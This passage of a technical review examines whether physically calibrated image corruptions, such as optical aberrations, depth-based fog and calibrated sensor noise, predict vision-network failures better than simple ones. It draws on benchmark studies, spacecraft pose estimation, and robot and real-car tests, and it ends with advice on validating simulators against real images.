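ResNet101 was the best of the five networks under every blur at every severity, but the order of networks with similar scores depended on the blur. At severity 3, MobileNet was 1.1 points better than ResNeXt50 under the disk and 2.2 points worse under coma. Testing with the disk alone would therefore have identified the best network, but might have led a tester to the wrong choice between two close candidates.

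Müller and colleagues ran their main comparison of rankings on 70 networks and the full set of classes. They used Kendall's tau, the share of network pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau between the disk blur and the optical blurs averaged 0.276. Ignoring ties, the order matched for about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

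Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, repeated this with updated networks. Among the 50 networks that performed best under disk blur at severity 4, the average tau was 0.21. When they excluded networks with special robustness training, tau rose to between 0.29 and 0.36 for three of the blurs. For coma it was 0.06, indistinguishable from no relation.

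These figures probably exaggerate the practical disagreement. Selecting the best 50 narrows the range of scores, and tau gives the same weight to a swap between networks half a point apart as to one between networks 20 points apart. A tester would also want to know how much accuracy they lose by using the wrong test to choose a network.

Müller and colleagues also based the ranking on each optical blur instead of the disk, and the correlations were similarly weak. A physically derived coma blur therefore predicts the ranking under trefoil about as poorly as the disk does. Physical accuracy helps only if the tester simulates the aberration that the camera has.

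Across eight detectors, the optical blurs lowered mean average precision from 46.8 to 25.7 on average. The effect of blur shape on class confusion depended on the detector's design. At severity 3, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN confused object classes most often under astigmatism and coma and least often under the disk blur, so the simple test understated these errors. Blur shape made little difference to class confusion in DINO, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN.

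OpticsBench applies one aberration at a time, but a real lens mixes several. The 2025 paper therefore adds LensCorruptions, a set of blurs calculated from the published designs of 100 photographic lenses. Müller and colleagues chose the 100 lenses from 718 to cover the whole range of sharpness, and traced light through each one to five distances from the image centre. They report that performance varied considerably on this set too. But these are still calculated blurs applied to existing photographs, so it remains unsettled which test better predicts performance on real blurred images.

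In an earlier experiment, an object detector performed almost equally well with different approximations of the same lens. According to *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey of wide-angle car cameras, researchers in 2022 simulated a simple three-element lens on 10,000 driving pictures. The detector's average precision fell from 61% to between 54% and 55%, depending on the approximation. OpticsBench, by contrast, compares blurs of quite different shapes. A rough model of the right lens may be good enough for a detector even if a generic disk-shaped blur is not.

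### Corruptions that use scene depth

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones. ImageNet-C ignores distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or shape of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model

$$I = R\,t + A(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

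where R is the clean colour of a pixel, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness. With β at 0.1 per metre, 61% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through, but only 14% from one at 20 metres.

To match strength, Kar and colleagues adjusted each corruption until its average structural similarity to the clean pictures equalled that of the flat version at the same severity. Corruptions without a flat version only had to stay in a similar range. The main test set had 16,000 indoor pictures, and the main tasks were to estimate the depth of each point and the direction each surface faces.

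They conclude that the new depth-based corruptions expose weaknesses that flat ones miss, a finding that *AegisBench* cites. The average errors support this only in part. When estimating surface direction, four networks that had not trained on corruptions made slightly larger errors under the flat set than under the depth-based one, for example 6.43 against 6.13 on the paper's scale. Three networks that had trained on flat corruptions made larger errors under the depth-based set, but by at most 0.16. The two sets also contain different kinds of corruption, so these averages don't isolate the effect of depth.

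Training on flat corruptions lowered one network's error by 10% on the flat set but by only 3% on the depth-based set, so the robustness transferred poorly. For a network trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions, the depth-based test gives a worse but probably more realistic result. This finding is again about training, but it also shows why a test should include corruptions the network wasn't trained on.

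The two sets ranked image classifiers in broadly the same order, with a few exceptions. On the flat set, a network trained with ANT, which adds specially chosen noise to the training pictures, did better than one trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each picture. On the depth-based set, they did about equally well. Three of the flat set's 15 corruptions are types of noise, which may have helped ANT. If so, the ranking changed because of the mix of corruptions and not because of depth.

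Kar and colleagues also compared how one network's errors varied from corruption to corruption. The mean correlation was 0.30 between a flat corruption and a depth-based one, 0.32 between two flat ones and 0.28 between two depth-based ones. Müller and colleagues found the same pattern with lens blurs. Both results support testing several different corruptions as much as they support testing physical ones.

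Labelled photographs with real focus blur are scarce, so Kar and colleagues tested their depth-based blur against blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial graphics program, on 200 rendered scenes. The network's errors under the two blurs had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between errors under After Effects blur and flat defocus blur was clearly weaker. The depth-based blur is therefore a good substitute for resource-intensive rendering, although After Effects is itself a simulation.

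### Calibrated noise for person detection

A comparison of calibrated camera noise with Gaussian noise should specify how the two differ, because calibrated noise can itself be Gaussian. *Rawgment* uses a normal distribution whose variance rises with brightness, rather than a more detailed noise model, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, which makes it easy to account for noise already in the photograph. Simulated noise can have the wrong strength, dependence on brightness or distribution shape, and each error may affect a detector differently.

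Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested the strength of the noise against real dark photographs. They paired each of 500 people from well-lit RAW photographs with a person of similar size from a dark one. They darkened the well-lit pictures to the same number of electrons per pixel as the dark ones and ran a detector on both sets. They repeated this three times with different people.

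One version of the darkened pictures had the shot noise of a real exposure at that light level. Another only had every pixel scaled down. A pixel with 1,000 electrons has shot noise of about 32 electrons. At a tenth of the light, a real exposure would give 100 ± 10 electrons, but scaling gives 100 ± 3. The scaled version therefore has too little noise, and it tests the effect of leaving noise out, not the effect of Gaussian noise. The table shows the mean average precision, with the standard deviation over the three repeats.

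| Test pictures | Precision |
|---|---|
| Real dark photographs | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Darkened with correct shot noise, gain matched | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| As above, with read noise and black level also matched | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Scaled down without extra noise, gain matched | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Scaled down without extra noise, gain not matched | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

The calibrated noise brought the score only 0.02 closer to the real one, a difference that is suggestive at best with three repeats. Matching the read noise and the black level (the constant offset in the dark) made no visible difference. The camera's gain mattered more. Without the higher gain that a camera uses in the dark, the pictures had lower pixel values and the score dropped below the real one.

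In a separate test, Pais and colleagues lowered the light step by step. When the pixels showing people averaged 14 electrons each, precision was 0.10 at the original gain and 0.26 with the gain raised to compensate. A tester who did not raise the gain would greatly overstate the light level at which this detector begins to fail, even if the shot noise were realistic.

This nearly null result applies narrowly, because the detector had trained on RAW photographs from the same collection, including dark ones. Over the whole test set, its precision stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 from the people who appeared darkest in the images to those who appeared brightest. Real darkness did so little harm that no noise model could have revealed many missed failures. The people in the dark photographs also differ from those in the bright ones in pose, background and perhaps label quality.

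The evidence for calibrated noise in recognition is therefore mixed. Wei and colleagues' full noise model helped a detector find more objects in denoised images, but their experiment, like the single-photon one, changed the training data. Neither they nor Pais and colleagues tested an unmodified detector on both calibrated noise and plain Gaussian noise of equal mean squared error.

### Results by study

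The table gives the most that each comparison supports under the conditions set out above.

| Comparison | Strength matched on | Real images as referee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergaert and colleagues: varied or uniform dark counts | Average dark count | Yes | A missed failure at 0.15 lux for a network trained on the simple noise, almost nothing in brighter light |
| Müller and colleagues: optical or disk-shaped blur | Sharpness and image similarity | No | Changed rankings, mainly between close competitors, and changed severity |
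| *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*: approximations of one lens | The same lens | No | Almost nothing |
| Kar and colleagues: depth-based or flat corruptions | Average structural similarity | No, rendered images | A few changed rankings |
| Pais and colleagues: correct or missing shot noise | Light level and gain | Yes | A slight change in severity, within the range of chance |

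## Checks of physical simulators against real images

Failures in a simulated test matter only if they also occur with images from real cameras. Researchers can check this by comparing simulated and real images in terms of their pixel values, the output of a vision system, or the behaviour of a robot or car that the system steers. Agreement in one of these doesn't guarantee agreement in the others.

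### The Cornell box

The Cornell box is a standard test scene in computer graphics, an open box with one red wall, one green wall and a light at the top. It is simple to measure but has deep shadows and coloured light reflected between the walls. Lyu and colleagues built one from wood and matte paper, measured the spectra of the lamp and the paper, and photographed it with the Pixel 4a whose gain they had calibrated. They compared the camera's RAW values with those from a simulation of the scene, lens and sensor.

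| Property | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blur and depth of field | Sharp edges 0.3 and 0.5 metres away, with the focus on each in turn | Agreement within a few percent |
| Noise | Spread of green pixel values in 500 small, even patches | Nearly the same rise with brightness |
| Colour | 24 colour patches under three lights, in eight positions | Close agreement after corrections |
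| Darkening towards the edge | Brightness 3 mm from the centre of the sensor | About 60% darker in the simulation, 70% in the photograph |

At that distance from the centre, the simulated picture had 40% of the central brightness and the real one had 30%. Lyu and colleagues think the difference came from the layer of tiny lenses on top of the sensor, which the manufacturer's lens model leaves out. They used the measured darkening in their later simulations. The sensor's published colour sensitivities also fitted poorly, so they corrected them with photographs of a colour chart.

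Corrections like these are normal in a calibrated camera model, but they weaken the check. Once the simulation includes the measured darkening, a match in brightness across the picture no longer tests the lens model. The simulation of cosmic-ray tracks in phones has the same weakness, because Li and colleagues chose its voltage to fit the tracks. The agreement on blur and noise is stronger evidence, because the lens model came from the manufacturer and the noise parameters came from separate laboratory measurements, so neither depended on photographs of the box.

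Lyu and colleagues didn't run a vision system on the images. A blur error of a few percent would probably have little effect on such a system, since different approximations of the same lens barely changed a detector's score in the previous section's driving experiment. But the box contains only a few simple, mostly matte materials in clear air, and shiny metal and foil are harder to simulate.

### Spacecraft images from a fast renderer

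A spacecraft approaching a satellite has to estimate the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so developers train pose-estimation networks on synthetic images. SPEED, the dataset for a 2019 competition, paired synthetic images of a satellite called Tango with real photographs of a mockup. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) lists the results for the top ten entries. The score adds the relative position error to the rotation error in radians, so lower is better.

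All ten entries did worse on the real photographs, with errors 2.7 to 40 times as large and a median factor of 8.5. The winner's error rose from 0.0094 to 0.3752, and the runner-up's from 0.0215 to 0.1140. The winner's factor of 40 is partly due to its very small synthetic error, and it still had the third-lowest error on real photographs. The two tests ranked 37 of the 45 pairs of entries in the same order. The synthetic test therefore ranked the entries fairly well but badly understated their errors on real photographs.

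SPEED+, the successor to SPEED, has two sets of real photographs. One uses diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the other uses a narrow beam that imitates direct sunlight. Dolgov trained a simple network on synthetic images alone, three times with different random seeds, and tested it on all 9,531 photographs. The last column of the table gives the share of photographs in which the true orientation fell within an error range that should contain it 90% of the time.

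| Test images | Average rotation error | True orientation within the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic images | 18° | 89–90% |
| Real photographs, diffuse light | 67° | 21–27% |
| Real photographs, direct beam | 88° | 9–13% |

Random guessing would give an average error of about 126°, so the network had learned something that worked on real photographs. Its estimates were still far too inaccurate for navigation.

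Dolgov traces the gap to errors in shading and sensor saturation. The program that made the synthetic images uses a fast formula for the brightness of foil and metal instead of calculating how light travels, so it misses bright reflections and hard shadows. It also doesn't reproduce the way a real sensor saturates. The experiment therefore shows the errors a misspecified simulator can cause, but it isn't evidence that physically grounded simulation fails.

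Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The satellite is at similar distances from the camera in the synthetic and real images, so distance doesn't explain the larger errors. Under the direct beam, 2.8% of pixels in the real images are saturated, compared with 0.07% in the synthetic images. But saturation can't explain the error under diffuse light, which is almost four times the synthetic error even though only 0.08% of pixels are saturated. Dolgov didn't add the missing effects to the renderer one at a time, so the cause is plausible but unproven. Rendering the same poses with realistic foil, and then with a realistic sensor, would show how much of the gap each effect accounts for.

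Better scores on synthetic images didn't always carry over to real ones. In an earlier version of the network, Dolgov left the image-processing layers unchanged and trained only the final part. More training images and richer input to that part cut the synthetic error from 95° to 59°, but the error under the direct beam fell only from 117° to 114°. Retraining the last group of image-processing layers reduced the synthetic error to 18° and the direct-beam error to 88°.

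Dolgov also tried ad hoc changes to the training images, including random brightness, blur, noise and a soft patch of glare. With the retrained layers, these changes reduced the error under diffuse light from 67° to 57°, and all three training runs improved. Under the direct beam, the error changed by less than it varied between runs. Dolgov's explanation is that the ad hoc changes imitate gentle variations in lighting but not hard shadows or sharp reflections.

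### Error ranges calibrated on synthetic images

To find the 90% range, Dolgov measured the network's errors on 1,000 synthetic images it hadn't trained on and took the angle that 90% of the errors stayed below, about 0.5 radians (29°). The method is reliable only if later images resemble the calibration images, and the real photographs didn't.

Under the direct beam, the range would have to grow to about 2.8 radians, or 160°, to contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The share of all possible orientations within an angle α of a given one is

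$$F(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha - \sin\alpha}{\pi}$$

A range of 0.5 radians includes 0.7% of all orientations. A range of 2.8 radians includes about 78%, so it is almost useless to a navigator.

The experiment shows that an error range calibrated on synthetic images can be badly wrong on real ones. It does not establish Dolgov's broader conclusion that the network is confident when it is wrong, because the range has the same width for every picture and could not widen for a difficult one. A method that estimates uncertainty for each picture might give some warning. Adapting the network to unlabelled real photographs reduced its errors, but the original range still contained the true orientation in at most 20% of the direct-beam photographs.

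Navigation software often combines a camera's estimate with readings from other sensors and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. If the camera's stated error comes from a misspecified simulator, the software will give the camera's estimate too much weight in the conditions where the camera performs worst.

### Mechanism parity

A vision system can produce the same output for a simulated image and a real one for different reasons. A steering network might choose the same angle for both, but respond to the lane markings in the photograph and to an artefact in the sky in the simulated copy. A simulated test with faded lane markings would then be weak evidence of how the network handles faded markings on a real road.

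In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) propose that testers check for mechanism parity, which means that a fixed network bases its output on similar evidence in matching real and synthetic images. Testers would also check the appearance of the images and the agreement of the outputs.

To find the evidence in an image x, an optimiser looks for a slightly altered image x* that shifts the network's output by about 0.1 while changing the pixels as little as possible. The places where x* differs from x form an evidence map M. Safaei and colleagues average each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculate the distance between the real and synthetic maps as

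$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M_{\text{real},p} - M_{\text{syn},p}\right)^2$$

A smaller distance means that the network responded to more similar parts of the two images.

Their main example tests whether the distance can detect a network that gives the right output for the wrong reason. They made two copies of a steering network and added a small patch to the training images. For one copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering angle and the road was useless. For the other, the patch was useless, so the network still had to rely on the road.

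They then took 60 new frames and set the patch to encode the original network's own steering angle. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical outputs, so a test of outputs alone could not have told them apart. But the evidence map of the copy that read the patch was 2.1 times as far from the original's map as the road-following copy's was. The patch covered 4.9% of the frame but contained about 17% of the patch-reading copy's evidence, 3.5 times what chance would give.

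The example shows that the measure can detect a known change of mechanism, but it compares different networks on the same images. Validating a simulator requires comparing one network's behavior on real and synthetic images. Safaei and colleagues did this with 96 real driving scenes and synthetic counterparts from ten image generators. The generators are diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures from examples, so the results don't directly concern physical simulation.

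Three networks gave 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them (14.8%), the synthetic image looked right and gave a similar output, but the evidence had shifted. If the quality of the match were unrelated to the shift in evidence, 13.5% would have met the same criteria, or about 37 fewer cases. Most of the 426 are therefore what the chosen cut-offs would produce anyway, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often simulated tests mislead.

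The evidence maps are also uncertain. Safaei and colleagues recalculated the distances with a second explanation method. The two methods agreed well for the network that finds drivable road (rank correlation 0.87) but poorly for the steering and lane-line networks (0.13 and 0.11). A large distance could therefore reflect the explanation method as much as the simulator. Safaei and colleagues sensibly recommend using the measure to pick out suspicious scenes, not to certify a simulator.

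### Simulated failures on a physical robot

Comparing single images can't show what a moving machine will do, because a steering error changes the next camera image, and small errors can then build up or correct themselves. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested this with a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track. A neural network turns its camera images into speed and steering commands.

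Each perturbation consisted of up to ten small circles of Gaussian noise. A program searched for circles that changed the steering most while altering the fewest pixels. Sohail and colleagues ran 600 perturbations in a robot simulator and repeated 60 on the physical robot, half of which had caused a failure in simulation. They compared one physical run of each with two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons.

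| | Physical robot left the track | Physical robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) recurred on the physical robot. But the robot also failed in 28 (47%) of the 59 cases that were safe in simulation. Failures in this simulator were therefore a reliable warning, but only slightly more than half of its passes held on the robot.

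The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the physical robot failed with 43 of the 60 perturbations, so always predicting failure would have been right in 72% of cases. The simulator did considerably better than that, but it missed a third of the physical failures.

The two tracks also had different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was a U with tighter turns, which left less room to recover from a steering error. Some of the 28 missed failures may therefore be due to the harder track rather than to faults in the simulated camera or robot. Each perturbation had only one physical run, so some may also be due to chance.

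Among the 27 perturbations that caused failures in both settings, those that caused failure sooner in simulation tended to do so on the robot too. The correlation between failure times was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.81 if each perturbation is treated as one observation. The noise was generated by the same simple method in both settings, so the experiment tests the simulated scene and robot, but not a physical model of noise.

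### From recorded driving to a real car

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared 32 image perturbations on two driver-assistance networks. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer make out the scene, then divided the range below that point into five equal steps. Every category of perturbation exposed failures, on single images and in driving simulators. But levels chosen by eye don't correspond to measured amounts of rain or noise, and the simulator results don't establish whether a real car would fail.

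In a follow-up, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 perturbations of camera images and lidar data (distances measured with a laser). They first applied the perturbations to recorded data and measured how much the output changed. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers, a hardware-in-the-loop test, to see which perturbations ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h past parked vehicles on a public street.

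The table shows five of the camera perturbations. The offline error is the mean squared change in steering on recorded images, averaged over all severities.

| Perturbation | Offline error | Road test at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed by oversteering |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed by oversteering |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed the route |
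| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |

Gaussian noise and the high-pass filter had the same offline error but different outcomes on the road. Across all the camera tests, offline error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. None of the five settings with the largest offline errors were among the five with the highest failure rates. This lack of overlap may mean little, because most settings seem to have had only one road run and many must have tied for the highest failure rate. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was weaker, at 0.40.

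Unlike Sohail and colleagues, Lambertenghi and colleagues don't report what share of failures recurred, because their offline tests measure changes in output and don't have a pass or fail result. Their results show that tests on recorded images are a limited guide to how a system will drive, even when the perturbation is accurate. A tester who simulates radiation on recorded frames would face the same limit.

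The study also shows what physical detail can cost. Two physically based snow models for lidar took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per scan, while the car needed a result within 0.2 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced such models with a quick approximation in which a point at distance d survives with probability

$$P = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where α sets the density of the weather. If α is 0.02 per metre, for example, 82% of points at 10 metres survive and 37% of those at 50 metres.

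Some of these approximations were more effective than the slower models in the sense that they disturbed the system more, but that doesn't make them more accurate. With the approximate fog, the lidar system kept 77% of its original detections on average, compared with 88% and 95% under the two physically based fog models. The car failed at every severity of the approximate fog, but the physical models were too slow to test on the road. The approximate fog may have exposed a real weakness or may have been too strong, and recordings in real fog would be needed to tell which.

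The strongest result in favour of simple perturbations comes from training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, then tested it in the real world with wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one, although most of the perturbations did not accurately model these conditions. The retrained network also had about twice as many training images, and every run used the street on which both networks had trained, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. The result is still good evidence that training images can be useful without being physically accurate, but it doesn't show that a simple test can predict when a network will fail.

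### Validating a simulated test

A tester should check a simulator against real images that were not used to calibrate it. For radiation, the tester could fit the simulator to dark frames at two dose rates and predict the frames at a third. The prediction should cover the number, brightness and shape of the tracks, and the hot pixels that persist between frames. Lit scenes need a separate check, because light changes how much a given charge alters the final image.

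The next step is to run the same vision system on real and simulated versions of the same scenes and compare the errors picture by picture. Suppose a detector makes mistakes on 40 of 200 scenes when a real camera is irradiated. It also makes 40 mistakes with simulated radiation, and 30 of them are on the same scenes. With Gaussian noise at a strength that again causes 40 mistakes, only 10 are on the same scenes. Chance alone would produce about 8. All three tests give an accuracy of 80%, but the Gaussian test says almost nothing about which scenes are dangerous. (These numbers are invented.)

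A second real exposure of each scene would show how much agreement is possible. Particles arrive at random, so even two real exposures won't cause exactly the same mistakes. If they share 32 mistakes, a simulator whose images share 30 with the first exposure is nearly as good as repeating the experiment.

The tester should report both the share of simulated failures that recur on real images and the share of real failures that the simulator misses. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix can tolerate missed failures if the reported ones are genuine. Someone certifying a system needs to know how often it fails in reality after passing in simulation, which takes many real trials to measure. Even if real trials confirm all of 60 independent simulated passes, the true failure rate among such passes could still be about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

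Simple noise needs the same checks if a tester uses it to predict performance in the field. Adding Gaussian noise to a finished picture assumes that the camera's errors are independent between pixels, equally strong in bright and dark areas, and almost never extreme. These assumptions are easier to state and test than the layer thickness and electric field assumed in a transport simulation, but they are no more likely to be true. If a simple formula finds the same real failures as the detailed simulation, the tester can use the formula and save computing time.
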